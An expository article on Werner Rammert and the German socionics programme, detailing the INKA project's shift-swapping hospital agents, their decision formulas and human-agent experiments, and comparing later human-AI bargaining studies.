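# Werner Rammert and socionics: sociology and multi-agent systems research

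## What was socionics, and what was Rammert's part in it?

Socionics (German: *Sozionik*) was a German research programme in which sociologists and computer scientists worked in pairs. They designed software based on models from social theory and used it to test the theory. The German Research Foundation (DFG), Germany's main public funder of basic research, paid for the programme from 1999 to 2005. It is unrelated to the personality typology of the same name.

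Werner Rammert, a sociologist of technology at the Technical University of Berlin, was one of the programme's four initiators. He had edited a book on sociology and artificial intelligence in 1995 and had studied how people used expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. Within socionics he led the Berlin project INKA with the computer scientist Hans-Dieter Burkhard. Alongside that work, he developed his thesis of distributed agency, that people, machines and programs share in action.

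### Agents and the problem of order

For much of AI's early history, researchers tried to reproduce the reasoning of a single mind. Around 1980 some of them, at first in the United States, began to split hard problems among many cooperating programs. This branch became known as distributed artificial intelligence (DAI). Under one of its earliest definitions, cited in Schulz-Schaeffer (1998), DAI deals with problems for which a single problem-solver seems unsuitable and several together seem useful. Researchers call the cooperating programs agents. *Begleitforschung als Reflexionsinstrument von Wissenschaftskooperationen am Beispiel der Sozionik* (Beck and Hillebrandt, 2006) defines an agent as a program that controls its own behaviour and can adjust its actions to those of other agents. A multi-agent system is a set of such programs working on a common problem.

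Part of the case for involving sociologists in building such a system goes back to the American computer scientist Carl Hewitt, whose 1977 work is recounted in *Naming the Unnamable* (Malsch, 2000). A program reasons from a limited body of facts and rules, which Hewitt called a microtheory. Two microtheories can each be free of contradiction and still lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a warehouse's records may show that an order can go out today, while the haulier's records show that it can't. More deduction won't resolve the conflict, so the two sides have to negotiate. Negotiation became one of the first social ideas that DAI researchers adopted. The problem is harder in what Hewitt called open systems, where parts join or drop out while the whole keeps running and nobody has a complete picture.

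Les Gasser, another American pioneer of DAI, complained in 1991 that AI was "largely a-social". He wanted more than programs that exchange messages. He argued, for example, that a commitment exists between parties and can't be derived from the properties of single agents. This was an objection to an influential account by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, which treated an intention as a choice plus a commitment to it, and so placed commitment within a single agent. Gasser concluded that designers should start from several actors and their dealings with each other. He took this idea from the social psychologist George Herbert Mead, who held that people acquire their minds through contact with other people.

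Autonomy can also lead to disorder. The computer scientist Nicholas Jennings pointed out in 1993 that autonomous programs may mislead one another, compete for a resource that only one of them can have, undo each other's work or do the same job twice. In *Socionics*, the introduction to a journal issue of the programme's results, Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007) recognise in this the classical question of their own discipline, sociology, of how order holds among actors who decide for themselves.

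Designers of electronic marketplaces considered stricter rules, such as built-in norms of good behaviour, a gatekeeper agent at the entrance, and a way of tracing each agent to a legally responsible owner. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer argue that rules alone are not enough, because a marketplace needs some unpredictable individual action to survive and because even perfectly well-behaved agents get in each other's way once there are enough of them. The engineer controls what each agent does locally, while the task usually concerns the whole system. Agents could in principle work out their own norms by making contracts, but this is circular, since a contract binds only where some institution already enforces it.

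Sociologists have argued over that circle for a century. Some explain social structure from the bottom up, as the outcome of what individuals do, while others explain what individuals do from the top down, by the structures they live in. DAI researchers had arrived at their own version of this dispute when they asked whether the engineer should fix the rules of coordination beforehand or let the agents find them at run time.

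### Borrowing from society

The word *Sozionik* combines *Soziologie* and *Informatik* and is patterned on *Bionik* (bionics), the practice of modelling technology on living things. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer give the example of Velcro, whose designer copied the burrs that cling to animals' fur. In *SOZIONIK*, published in a German AI journal, Malsch, Florian and colleagues (1996) asked how technology can similarly learn from society. They were attracted by the robustness of social systems, which tolerate faults, repair themselves and adapt faster than biological populations do. These properties would be desirable in very large computer networks.

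The comparison is weak in one respect, because nobody can examine an institution under a microscope as an engineer can examine a burr. Malsch and colleagues based their case for involving sociologists on this difference. They argued that we know social facts only through concepts, and that the concepts people form from everyday experience are poor. The DAI literature was full of "teams" and "societies" of helpful or selfish agents. In *SOCIONICS*, the programme's English-language announcement, Müller, Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (1998) gave DAI writers two options. They could admit that such words merely simplify a technical description, or they could do what socionics was meant to do, which was to give up "folks-sociology" and evaluate real sociological theories as designs.

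The 1996 article itself gives a reason to doubt that a better theory of society makes for better software. It notes that neural networks can be useful to computer scientists even if they reveal nothing about brains. Programmers rework a borrowed metaphor until hardly anything of the original remains, so a naive metaphor might inspire an engineer just as well as a sound theory.

Malsch granted in 2000 that this could turn out to be so. He could also point to two successes. Each of Hewitt's programs had "acquaintances", a limited set of other programs it could address, and Gasser's agents carried models of the agents around them. Both devices had become commonplace. They are good evidence that a social idea can become a working mechanism, but weaker evidence for socionics, because they came years before it and most researchers who used them did not notice the link to social theory.

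As a test, Malsch proposed translating at least two sociological theories into agent systems as faithfully as possible, then comparing the results with each other and with systems that did not draw on sociology. The translations had to be faithful because, if nobody could tell which theorist a program's "structure" came from, the translators would have lost what they wanted to test. He did not work out the measures that such a comparison would need.

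Sociologists had doubts too. Dederichs and Florian (2000), in *Ad-hoc-Gruppe „Sozionik“*, report on five socionics talks at a sociology congress. After three of them, the discussion turned to how the new models differed from rational choice, which assumes that actors calculate which option serves them best, and whether rational choice would have done the job more simply. Scheuermann (2000) went further in *Menschliche und technische 'Agency'*, a working paper from Rammert's own group. He argued that sociological concepts lose part of their meaning when programmers transfer them to machines, so a socially faithful design guarantees neither more capable software nor software that users accept more readily.

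### Three aims

Malsch set socionics three aims and gave each its own standard of success.

- **Better sociology.** Multi-agent systems let a researcher model individual action and social structure together, which older simulations of variables such as age and income could not do. A running program proves nothing here. Sociologists have to find the argument convincing once somebody has translated it back into ordinary sociological prose.
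- **Better software.** Here the truth of the theory does not matter. Speed, efficiency, elegance and ease of maintenance do.
- **An understanding of mixed societies of people and agents.** The standard is whether such arrangements work in practice, and what they do to the people in them.

Rammert's project took up the last of these aims, which concerned hybrid systems, in which human actors and artificial agents both take part and affect each other. Müller and colleagues illustrated the idea with a thought experiment in which everyone, from children to pensioners, owns a team of electronic assistants, one for school or work, one for the family and one for leisure. Each assistant has information about some of its owner's goals. The assistants would have to deal with one another, and so would form an electronic society. That society would be tied to the human one from the start through the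 assistants' owners.

Some problems were easy to foresee. People's preferences are inconsistent, but the agent models of the time assumed complete and transparent plans, and critics had already called such agents over-rational and over-cooperative. Bringing a newcomer into a human team is also complicated and goes differently almost every time, while adding an agent to a multi-agent system is routine. Malsch saw a deeper oddity in that we ordinarily expect a technology to do what its makers intend, but nobody controls a society in that sense. A machine that really worked like a society would therefore be either useless or dangerous by normal engineering standards.

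### The programme

The term "socionics" is slightly older than 1996, the date Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer give, since an article from that year credits it to a talk Malsch gave in June 1995. The field itself is older. In 1988 a group of American researchers, including Gasser, wrote a paper on coordinated problem-solving by people and computers called "The Unnamable", to which Malsch responded with a title of his own. In *Zur Sozionik*, he recalls that when he explained socionics as a mutual transfer of concepts between AI and sociology, well-informed people often asked what was so excitingly new about that.

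The DFG opened the six-year programme in 1998 under the full title "Socionics: Exploring and Modelling Artificial Sociality". The computer scientists Wilfried Brauer and Hans Jürgen Müller initiated it with the sociologists Rammert and Thomas Malsch, and Malsch coordinated it. Müller and colleagues announced up to sixteen projects and funding for about 100 person-years, or roughly seventeen people working full time over the six years.

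The programme strictly required a sociology team and a computer science team to apply together as a tandem and share responsibility for the project. Malsch wanted the two sides to challenge each other. Sociologists should be curious about what a computer could do with their theories, but should resist when a programmer trivialised them. Some rotation of jobs would keep each side from retreating into its own half of the work. Beck and Hillebrandt, who studied the collaboration, stress that the programme prescribed no method for it and that the participants regarded their work as basic research, not product development.

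More than twenty tandems applied, comprising over forty research teams. Six tandems were accepted, with twelve teams from universities in Aachen, Bamberg, Berlin, Chemnitz, Hamburg, Konstanz, Munich and Saarbrücken. The organisers had hoped to begin in early spring 1999, but the first projects started that October.

Five of the tandems presented results in the 2007 journal issue. Apart from INKA, Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer summarise them as follows:

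- The COM/TE project borrowed the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view of society as chains of **communication**, and simulated how messages gain or lose visibility as later messages refer to them, leaving out the people who write and read them.
- The Empirical Semantics project borrowed the idea that a message means what its hearers **expect** to follow from it, and had programs learn such expectations by recording which events came after which messages.
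- The Social Reputation project treated **reputation** as a resource that an actor holds only in the opinion of others, and compared how well agents chose trustworthy partners by personal experience, by a partner's group membership or by the ratings of an impartial agency.
- The ASKO project borrowed theories of **self-organisation** and wrote them out as Petri nets, a mathematical notation for processes, which also exposed gaps and inconsistencies in the theories.

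Of the five projects, only the Berlin one had people and agents take part in the same negotiations. The others were experiments on artificial societies without human participants. The scale was also modest. The reputation simulation had 90 agents offering services and 30 customers, whereas Malsch had written of networks of thousands. Dederichs and Florian wrote in the autumn of 2000 that most of the chosen cases did not yet show the necessary connection to very large, open systems.

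### Rammert's starting point

Rammert's opening statement was the chapter "Giddens und die Gesellschaft der Heinzelmännchen" in *Sozionik* (1998), a volume Malsch edited. The title refers to the British sociologist Anthony Giddens and to the *Heinzelmännchen*, the helpful gnomes of a Cologne legend who finish the craftsmen's work while the craftsmen sleep. The gnomes are a good image for software agents, which also work out of sight. When Malsch listed the major social theories that had already been considered for translation into agent systems, he named Rammert's chapter as an attempt with Giddens's theory, alongside attempts with the theories of Luhmann and the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu.

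The choice suits the problem of order. In Giddens's theory of structuration, structures both limit action and make it possible, and they last only because people keep reproducing them through their actions. A designer who follows Giddens therefore need not choose between fixing the rules in advance and having the agents invent them from nothing. The agents would start with rules and maintain or change them by using them.

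Scheuermann also worked from Giddens. He argued that agents are not partners comparable to people, because human actors interpret their situation and can reshape it, and programs do neither in the same sense. He still wanted sociologists to study the mixed settings in which people meet agents, and to develop a theory of how the two interact. His paper also quotes another text of 1998, in which Rammert describes socionics as an "experimental interaction between two different epistemic cultures", meaning communities with different ideas of what counts as knowledge.

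Rammert used a separate word, interactivity, for dealings between people and machines. *Technik als verteilte Aktion* (Rammert 2002) distinguishes three ways in which technology can be active: in action towards its surroundings, in interaction with other technical elements, and in interactivity with people and social systems. Sociologists already used "interaction" for what happens between people, so in Rammert's vocabulary the word covers dealings among people or among technical elements, but not between the two. Having a separate word lets a researcher describe what happens between a nurse and a program without first deciding whether the program is a colleague or only a tool.

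## How did the Berlin project turn sociology into software agents?

The Berlin tandem began with the problem, familiar to organisational sociologists, that an organisation's departments and professions want different things, and what makes sense for one can be a nuisance to another. In the project's proposal, *Integration kooperationsfähiger Agenten in komplexen Organisationen*, Burkhard and Rammert (2000) called this problem incoherence and asked what kind of software could cope with it.

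They described two existing strategies and thought both worked badly. Managers can force consistency on the organisation by formalising decisions and merging data, but staff resist. Alternatively, programmers can copy the organisation as it is, but then the software inherits the contradictions without the means that departments with incompatible goals have of handling them, such as striking a deal or forming a coalition. Rammert's side of the project had already studied two knowledge-based systems in hospitals, both of which failed, and blamed the failures on developers who had neglected the different social worlds of doctors and nurses.

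The proposed solution was a set of agents that negotiate. In *Enrolling software agents in human organizations*, Schulz-Schaeffer (2000), a member of the sociology team, explained that each agent represents one person or department. The goals of that person or department are fairly consistent, so the agent can be an ordinary, consistent program. Conflicts then arise between agents, which bargain over them. Burkhard and Rammert wanted to keep the incoherence needed for flexibility and acceptance, while imposing only as much coherence as control required. They conceded that only experiments could show the right balance.

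Organisations also seemed an easy place to start, because their members usually act less freely than they could elsewhere. Someone who negotiates for a department follows its instructions but has some leeway in dealing with others, which is roughly what a designer wants from an agent. An agent also needs to understand less when its job is narrower.

The proposal focused on treatment planning in the Charité, Berlin's university hospital. Departments there often kept results in their own databases, copied them by hand onto paper forms and sent the forms once a day by pneumatic tube. The first program would be a "patient agent", which would collect a patient's data from the departments and maintain an electronic record. Burkhard and Rammert planned three stages of two years each: a prototype that test subjects would try in a role-play, working agents for routine data exchange in parts of the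 Charité, and finally agents that could do some planning.

### From treatment plans to shift swaps

By 2002 the project was working on staff rosters instead. In *Die Modellierung praktischer Rollen für Verhandlungssysteme in Organisationen*, Meister, Urbig and colleagues (2002) describe how hospital managers draw up a ward's roster, which usually covers several months. The staff then swap single shifts to correct mistakes in the roster, get a particular evening off or earn the extra pay for nights and weekends.

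Meister and colleagues explain why shift swaps suited their model, but not why the project left treatment planning. The official roster and the informal trading are easy to tell apart. Managers deliberately leave room for the trading, and it happens so often that staff settle into habits. The proposal had already listed rostering among the future tasks of agents for doctors and nurses, so the change was smaller than it looks.

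The practical ambition shrank further. In *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings*, Meister, Schröter and colleagues (2007) used shift swaps as a real-life problem for studying people and agents together. They state that they were not developing a better tool for making rosters.

### Formal and practical roles

The agents' design is based on a distinction between formal and practical roles. A formal role is what an organisation's written rules require of someone in a given position. For a nurse, it covers her professional group, her place in the hierarchy and her ward. A practical role is what colleagues have come to expect of one another through their daily dealings. Everyone on a ward may know who always helps out and who never gives up a free weekend, although no job description mentions it.

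The team took the idea of practical roles from two sociologists. The American Ralph Turner argued in 1962 that people make sense of others by grouping their behaviour into consistent units that fit general types of actor. On this view, people work out roles as they deal with each other, rather than taking them from existing norms. The German Heinrich Popitz described "group figures" in 1967, the parts that people fall into in lasting informal groups, such as the source of ideas, the clown, the confidant, the diplomat and the scapegoat. Once the others expect jokes from the clown, he finds it hard to act differently.

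Ward staff would never get their work done if they had to bargain over everything from scratch. With practical roles, they know what to expect of each colleague and can go straight to a likely partner with a likely offer. The team called the result "shortened negotiations".

Some researchers doubted that anyone could model this informal side of work. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman had argued in 1987 for studying "situated action", what people do in their particular circumstances. If practice exists only in its particular setting, a programmer has nothing general to copy. Marc Berg and Pieter Toussaint, who wrote about computing in health care, criticised "the mantra of modelling" and defended the "forgotten powers of paper". Berg had often pointed out how much a simple medical form helps people coordinate their work.

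Meister, Urbig and colleagues (2003) argued in *Agents enacting social roles* that neither the formal nor the informal side of an organisation can be left out. Formal structures matter as far as members act on them, and repeated dealings produce expectations stable enough to write down. They called their task "formalize the non-formal", and in 2007 they still did not claim to have a comprehensive solution. Their approach is reasonable for shift swaps, where much the same situation recurs every day. It does not answer Suchman's objection where people improvise, because a program built on settled expectations contains only those that formed before the researchers arrived.

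### Social types and forms of capital

INKA codes practical roles as social types. Each agent has one type, which governs how it bargains and what others expect of it. The 2002 and 2003 versions had nine types: the mother, the justice fanatic, the bully, the workaholic, the fair one, the self-centred one, the harmony lover, the pleasure lover and the work avoider. Many of these names came from hospital staff. The names stood for patterns of expectation, so a man could be a "mother".

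After a second field study the team had six types. Meister and colleagues showed human participants in their experiment roughly the following profiles:

| Social type | Willing to compromise | Willing to negotiate | Preferred shifts | Values most | Cares little about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | low | average | early, night | money | reputation |
| Team | high | high | all | reputation, relationships with colleagues | money |
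| Uncooperative | low | low | all | knowledge | good relationships with colleagues |
| Self-confident | low | average | all | knowledge | good relationships with colleagues |
| Agreement-oriented | high | high | all | nothing in particular | money, reputation |
| Pleasure | average | average | late | money | reputation, knowledge |

The columns on what a type values draw on Bourdieu's view that people accumulate other kinds of capital besides money. The team used four kinds. Economic capital is pay, cultural capital is professional knowledge, social capital is good relationships, and organisational capital is the authority that comes with a post. In daily practice, organisational capital turns into symbolic capital, or reputation, because a senior nurse whom nobody respects can do little with her formal powers. Each type has an interest of 80 in the forms of capital it values, 20 in those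 it cares little about and 50 in the rest.

Shifts yield different amounts of money, relationships and symbolic capital. Some of the scores have an obvious basis. A weekend night scores 100 for money because it pays best, and 0 for relationships because the nurse works alone. Other scores are guesswork. In 2002 Meister and colleagues wrote that they could not yet link gains in symbolic capital to any particular shift, but the 2007 table gives every shift a score for it, from 16 for a weekday night to 48 for a weekend night.

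The types also changed between versions. The family type of 2007 has the same four interests as the mother of 2002, but the mother was open to early and late shifts, while the family type prefers early and night shifts. The fieldwork may well justify this change, but the change also shows how much the agents' behaviour depends on how the researchers interpreted a few wards.

### How an agent decides

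The architecture is called C-IPS, after the constraints on an agent and the three decisions it makes: the issue, the partner and the next step. Each decision has its own module, built on a standard scheme in which a program holds beliefs, ranks its desires and commits to one of them as an intention. Burkhard's group had used the same scheme for the software that won the simulated league at the first robot football world championship in 1997.

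Formal roles constrain what the agents can do. A nurse's agent cannot swap with a doctor's, and working-time law limits which shifts an agent may take on. An agent can offer only shifts that the roster assigns to it. In the 2003 version, each agent could also negotiate with only one partner at a time, and a separate program representing the administration had to confirm every swap.

Within these limits the agent chooses an issue, meaning a shift to get rid of. Every agent has a leisure interest in each shift, a number up to 100 for how much it wants that time off. Only shifts with a leisure interest above 75 can start a negotiation, and from these the agent picks the one with the lowest value. With the 2007 settings, the value of a shift *s* is

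u(s) = −132.8 × L(s) + c₁a₁(s) + c₂a₂(s) + c₃a₃(s) + c₄a₄(s)

Here L(s) is the leisure interest. The numbers a₁ to a₄ are the economic, cultural, social and symbolic capital the shift yields, and c₁ to c₄ are the agent's interest in each.

A family-type agent has interests of 80, 50, 50 and 20. A weekday late shift yields 10, 40, 10 and 22 units of capital, which are worth 800 + 2,000 + 500 + 440 = 3,740 to this agent. If it has a strong leisure interest of 90 that evening, the shift's value falls to 3,740 − 132.8 × 90 = −8,212. A weekday early shift yields 0, 40, 20 and 20 units, worth 3,400, and nothing is subtracted if the agent has no other plans that morning.

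The weight of 132.8 makes the deduction at the threshold of 75 equal to the largest gain any type of agent gets from a shift, the 9,960 that a family-type agent gains from a weekend night. So once a wish for free time is strong enough to start a negotiation, no shift brings enough money or reputation to be worth keeping. The 2002 formula instead multiplied the capital value by one minus the leisure interest (then a number from 0 to 1), so a strong wish could reduce a shift's value to zero but not below.

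The gain from a swap is the value of the shift received minus the value of the shift given away. For the family-type agent this is 3,400 − (−8,212) = 11,612. The journal's web version reverses the subtraction to u(s) − u(s′), where *s* is the shift given away and *s′* the one received, which would make the gain −11,612. The reversal must be a slip, because the next formula counts negative gains as zero, and agents would then seek only swaps that leave them worse off.

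That next formula ranks possible partners:

u(p) = ½ × (E_personal + E_type) × the sum of max(0, gain)² over all permitted swaps with *p*

E_personal records the agent's experience with that partner, and E_type its experience with everyone of the partner's social type. Squaring the gains favours one excellent swap over several mediocre ones. The squared gains add up to 100 million for a partner who can offer one swap worth 10,000, but only 75 million for one who can offer three worth 5,000 each, so the agent prefers the first if its past experience with both is the same. The agent also prefers partners whose type has no general dislike of the shift on offer. An agent that wants to give up a late shift will therefore try a pleasure type before another family type.

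At each step of the negotiation, an agent can make a proposal, ask for one, accept, break off or issue an ultimatum. Two thresholds, an acceptance line and a cancellation line, guide the choice. An agent proposes or accepts only swaps above its acceptance line, which falls over time. It breaks off if the other side proposes a swap below its cancellation line, which rises over time. Social types differ in where the lines start and how fast they move. A family-type agent at first accepts only the best swap available and lowers its demands slowly. An agreement-oriented agent will immediately settle for any swap in the upper half of the range between its best and worst swaps. An ultimatum moves the lines forward in time until they meet, leaving only yes or no as an answer.

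After a negotiation, the agent updates its trust in the partner. Each experience value starts at 0.5. After a success the agent multiplies the value by 0.95 and adds 0.05, and after a failure it only multiplies by 0.95. One success therefore raises trust from 0.5 to 0.525, and one failure lowers it to 0.475. The agent updates its experience with the partner's type in the same way, so a failed negotiation with one team-type colleague makes all others of that type slightly less attractive. This simple form of stereotyping lets an agent judge colleagues it has never dealt with.

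Because the modules were separate, people could also take part. The team could replace any module with a screen where a person made the decision, and could switch between program and person while the system was running.

### Building and revising the model

In 2003 Meister and colleagues described their way of working as a cycle of four stages. Sociologists and computer scientists first turn a theory or field observations into a model. They then implement it as software, run simulations to check both the program and its underlying assumptions, and finally bring people in. The team can return to the model from any stage, and members of both disciplines work together throughout.

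The team tested the agents by gradually giving them more freedom. In the first runs, the team prescribed both the issue and the partner, in the next only the issue, and in the last neither.

The simulations led to a change in how the agents handled altruism. The 2003 agents ranked swaps by a weighted sum of their own gain and their estimate of the partner's, with weights that depended on social type and past relations. Originally they used a single scale for accepting an offer and for breaking off. As a result, two "excess altruists", agents that gave more weight to the other's gain than to their own, could end up in something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side follows its own rule and both do worse than they need to.

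The team therefore introduced a second scale. An agent still accepted an offer based on the combined gain, but broke off if its own gain fell too low, which limited how generous an altruist could be. The example supports the team's claim that simulation can expose a flaw in a social model, since the problem appears only when two altruists interact. By 2007 the published rules had dropped the partner's gain and ranked swaps by the agent's own gain alone.

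### Roles that could not change

The agents could use practical roles but not develop new ones. The researchers assigned each agent a type, and it kept that type however its colleagues treated it. In 2007 Meister and colleagues called this "a very restrictive approach" and defended it as a way to keep both the modelling and the fieldwork manageable. Turner was interested in how people arrive at a shared view of one another, so software that contains only the resulting view leaves out much of what he meant by a role.

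The team simplified formal roles just as much. These roles limit what an agent may do, but agents cannot bend the rules, resist them or get them changed. In 2002 the team allowed each agent only one formal role to avoid conflicts between roles, although such conflicts are common in real organisations.

The team meant some of these limits to be temporary. In the 2002 paper, agents watched how others behaved and formed their own, possibly mistaken, impressions of each other's types, whereas the 2007 formulas treat a partner's type as known. In 2003 the team planned to let agents reuse negotiations that had gone well and occasionally try something new, so that routines could form. In 2007, learning and routines were still the next step.

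The project had thus moved some way from Rammert's starting point, Giddens's theory of structures that people remake as they act. Meister and colleagues had considered such theories and judged them "too encompassing and difficult" to model. Negotiations between the agents they built instead could change the roster and an agent's trust in its colleagues, but not the roles or the rules.

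## What happened when people and agents traded shifts?

The INKA team brought in volunteers from a hospital to find out how its agents worked with people. Each volunteer sat at a computer, played one of the six social types and traded shifts with the others in the group. The volunteers knew which types the others represented, but not which were programs. Meister and colleagues called this an "interactivity experiment", using Rammert's word for dealings between people and technical agents.

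Meister and colleagues chose a laboratory because an observer on a real ward can hardly tell which circumstances matter generally and which are peculiar to that ward. When they planned the experiment in 2003, they wanted hospital staff as participants because they needed people who had met the social types at work.

The team slowed the programs to human speed so that quick answers would not give them away. It also limited the participants' screen to the information an agent would have and the actions an agent could take. The system logged each step of the negotiations, so the researchers could later reconstruct who had done what.

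### Settings, hypotheses and score

The experiment used seventeen settings, each with twelve traders and a starting roster. They fell into four classes:

- In two homogeneous settings, all twelve traders had the same social type.
- In five group settings, there were three types with four traders each.
- In seven outsider settings, one type had only a single representative.
- In three heterogeneous settings, there were two traders of every type.

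The participants were people, agents or a mixture of both. According to Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer, the agent-only results came from simulation runs. There were few all-human runs.

The team tested three hypotheses:

1. A wide range of social types produces better rosters than a narrow one, because it leaves more room for deals.
2. The pattern in which the types are distributed is what matters, whichever types they are.
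3. The quality of the roster depends on whether the traders are all agents, all people or a mixture.

The team had a bolder hypothesis about people and agents in 2003. It predicted that each kind of group would have its own stable mixes of social types. It also expected mixed groups to do best, because it assumed that differences between traders are productive.

It measured the quality of a roster on a scale from 0 to 10:

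overall score = 0.8 × satisfaction + 0.2 × (10 − frustration)

Satisfaction is the average share of desired free time that traders in the group obtained, on a scale of 0 to 10. Frustration is the average share of their negotiations that failed, on the same scale. If traders get 80 per cent of the free time they wanted and 30 per cent of their negotiations fail, the score is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (10 − 3) = 7.8. If 60 per cent fail, the score drops only to 7.2.

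The 2003 plan contained a stricter measure, which marked a roster down if some traders did much better than others. It also gave a roster zero if a quarter or more of the staff did not work every kind of shift, because the hospital needs people who know the routines of every shift in an emergency. The 2007 formula has neither condition, so a roster could score well even if it left a few colleagues with nothing or if a hospital would have rejected it.

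### The results

Meister and colleagues report these average scores:

| Combination of types | Agents alone | Mixed | People alone | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 5.22 | 7.20 | 8.53 | 5.97 |
| Group | 6.80 | 8.02 | 8.45 | 7.26 |
| Outsider | 6.87 | 8.19 | 8.29 | 7.29 |
| Heterogeneous | 7.54 | 8.27 | 8.20 | 7.81 |
| All settings | 6.59 | 7.94 | 8.37 | |

Overall, heterogeneous settings scored higher than homogeneous ones, averaging 7.81 against 5.97. Traders with the same preferences tend to block each other. In a group of twelve family types, anyone who wants to give up a late shift will struggle to find a taker, because none of the others likes late shifts either. Variety mainly helped the agents; among people, homogeneous settings scored slightly higher.

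The hypothesis about patterns failed. Groups of four self-confident, four uncooperative and four agreement-oriented traders averaged 5.51. Groups of four family, four team and four pleasure types had the same pattern but averaged 8.86. Meister and colleagues concluded that the features of the individual types mattered more than the pattern, and joked that they had been "in some sense too successful" at building role-based behaviour.

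The design does not show which types made the difference. The uncooperative and agreement-oriented types are opposites, yet they have the same averages, 6.41 in group settings and 7.16 in outsider settings, because every group or outsider setting with one of them also contained the other. The two kinds of group also started from different rosters, which may account for part of the gap between 5.51 and 8.86.

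The team correctly predicted that the kind of trader would matter, but got the order wrong. Human-only groups came first with 8.37, mixed groups second with 7.94 and agent-only groups last with 6.59. Meister and colleagues called the human lead "irritating" because it contradicted their idea that difference is productive.

### Did people really do better?

The team watched the participants and suggested three reasons for the human lead. People interpreted their roles flexibly, whereas the agents had to behave exactly as their type prescribed. People also developed tactics, such as waiting for a promising offer or approaching a favourite partner whatever the shift. The agents could not do this because they had to make their decisions in a fixed order. Finally, people explored how their partners and the system tended to react, and used what they learned in later rounds.

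These explanations are plausible, but they account better for people beating agents than for all-human groups beating mixed ones. All-human groups led mixed groups by only 0.43 points. If the same share of negotiations fails, that amounts to about five percentage points more of the free time people wanted.

The lead also depended heavily on the setting. It was 1.33 points in homogeneous settings and 0.10 in outsider settings. Meister and colleagues suspected that the few all-human runs happened to involve types that did well. Heterogeneous settings are the fairest comparison in this respect, because every type takes part in equal numbers. In those settings, people alone (8.20) and mixed groups (8.27) scored about the same, and both scored higher than agents alone (7.54).

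Chance could also have produced a gap of 0.43. The same setting gave different scores in different runs, which Meister and colleagues considered their most serious problem. An early deal changes which deals are possible later, so small accidents at the start can have large effects. The team also found that every step of the score calculation strongly influenced the outcome. At first the calculation included a penalty for uneven results, but this produced purely statistical effects that had nothing to do with the negotiations.

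Participants did not always stick to their roles, and the team used the logs to find such errors and remove the affected settings. But it also counted flexible interpretation of roles as one of the human strengths, and it's hard to tell that apart from error. An agent of the family type weighs both money and free time when it compares swaps, but money does not count towards the overall score. A participant who forgot about the money and just tried to get the evening off could therefore score higher than an agent that stuck to its role.

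The experiment restricted both people and agents. The screen limited people to the few moves that agents could handle, so people could not explain why they needed an evening off or promise a favour in return. The agents lost their advantage of speed. The result might have been different without either restriction, but the experiment cannot show in which direction.

As a partial check, the team built a second, faster program with the same decision rules and compared it with the original step by step. They ran each setting 500 times with agents alone to see how far scores could vary by luck. Meister and colleagues then compared this range with one all-human run and one mixed run in each of two settings. The runs with people scored near the top of the range in the heterogeneous setting and above all 500 simulated runs in the setting with twelve family types.

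This is the best evidence that people contributed something the agents lacked. A lucky choice of types cannot explain it, since the simulated traders had the same types. It does not help compare people alone with mixed groups, because the spread among agents is a poor guide to how much human runs vary. The authors described their reading of the simulations as "soft".

### Trading with language models

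People did better than the agents, but these were hand-coded agents from the 2000s that could neither learn nor change tactics. More recent trading experiments have had different results.

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides, as when one nurse wants the evening off and another wants the late shift. Agents then played the same games from the same starting positions, but only among themselves. In the three-colour version, people achieved 59 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain, and the better of two language models 62 per cent.

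The best traders in that experiment were hand-coded and achieved between 74 and 80 per cent, depending on the version of the game. They estimated what the chips were worth to the other players and revised their estimates after every acceptance or refusal. INKA's agents adjusted only a general level of trust in a partner, so they may have been weak because they learned so little, rather than because they were hand-coded.

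In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of game to study people and AI together. Each of the 243 participants played three games and could use a different form of AI help in each one. An "Advisor" suggested trades, a "Coach" commented on the player's own proposals and a "Delegate" traded on the player's behalf. All three used the same language model, which did better than human traders when it played against copies of itself.

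Only access to the Delegate significantly raised a group's total gain, but 44 per cent of participants liked the Advisor best and only 19 per cent preferred the Delegate. When players made the final decision, they often changed or ignored the AI's proposals and returned to less profitable human habits. Meister and colleagues had credited human flexibility with the better rosters in their experiment, whereas human intervention in this game cost the groups money.

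### Hidden partners and shared costs

INKA's participants did not know who was a program, and this probably helped the agents. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal without the third. All the players were human, but some appeared to the others as AI. In groups that mixed apparent humans and apparent AIs, the apparent AIs earned about 18 per cent less per round (£0.725 compared with £0.879). They received less even in deals that all three players accepted.

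The researchers found little evidence that describing the AI as acting for a person helped. INKA's agents might therefore have got worse deals on a real ward, where colleagues would probably know who had sent a program to bargain, than they did in disguise.

It is also difficult to disguise a partner's identity once partners can talk freely. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 participants, coincidentally the same number, spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank. Their partner was either another person or an agent built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The researchers revealed the partner's identity only afterwards, but 94.5 per cent of those with an AI partner had already recognised that it was an AI.

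People with an AI partner produced 50 per cent more advertisements per worker. The text was better, but the pictures were worse and the advertisements were more alike. When the researchers ran a sample of the advertisements on the social network X, those made by human pairs and those made by human–AI pairs did about equally well.

The agents in that experiment also had something like INKA's social types. Ju and Aral gave each agent a random personality through its instructions, and *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (2025) analyses the effects on the 1,258 people with AI partners. The worst combination was an extraverted person with an agent instructed to be conscientious, which lowered the quality of the advertisements by 0.39 standard deviations. Random assignment let the researchers separate the effect of the agent's personality from that of the pairing. INKA could not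 do this because its types always appeared together.

The closest recent parallel to INKA's comparison of agents, people and mixed groups is a traffic experiment. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), groups of twenty chose between two roads in each of 40 rounds. A journey took 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of players on the same road, so everyone took 60 minutes if the group split evenly. Each round, the players received a tip naming the road that had been less crowded and warning that many others might now switch to it.

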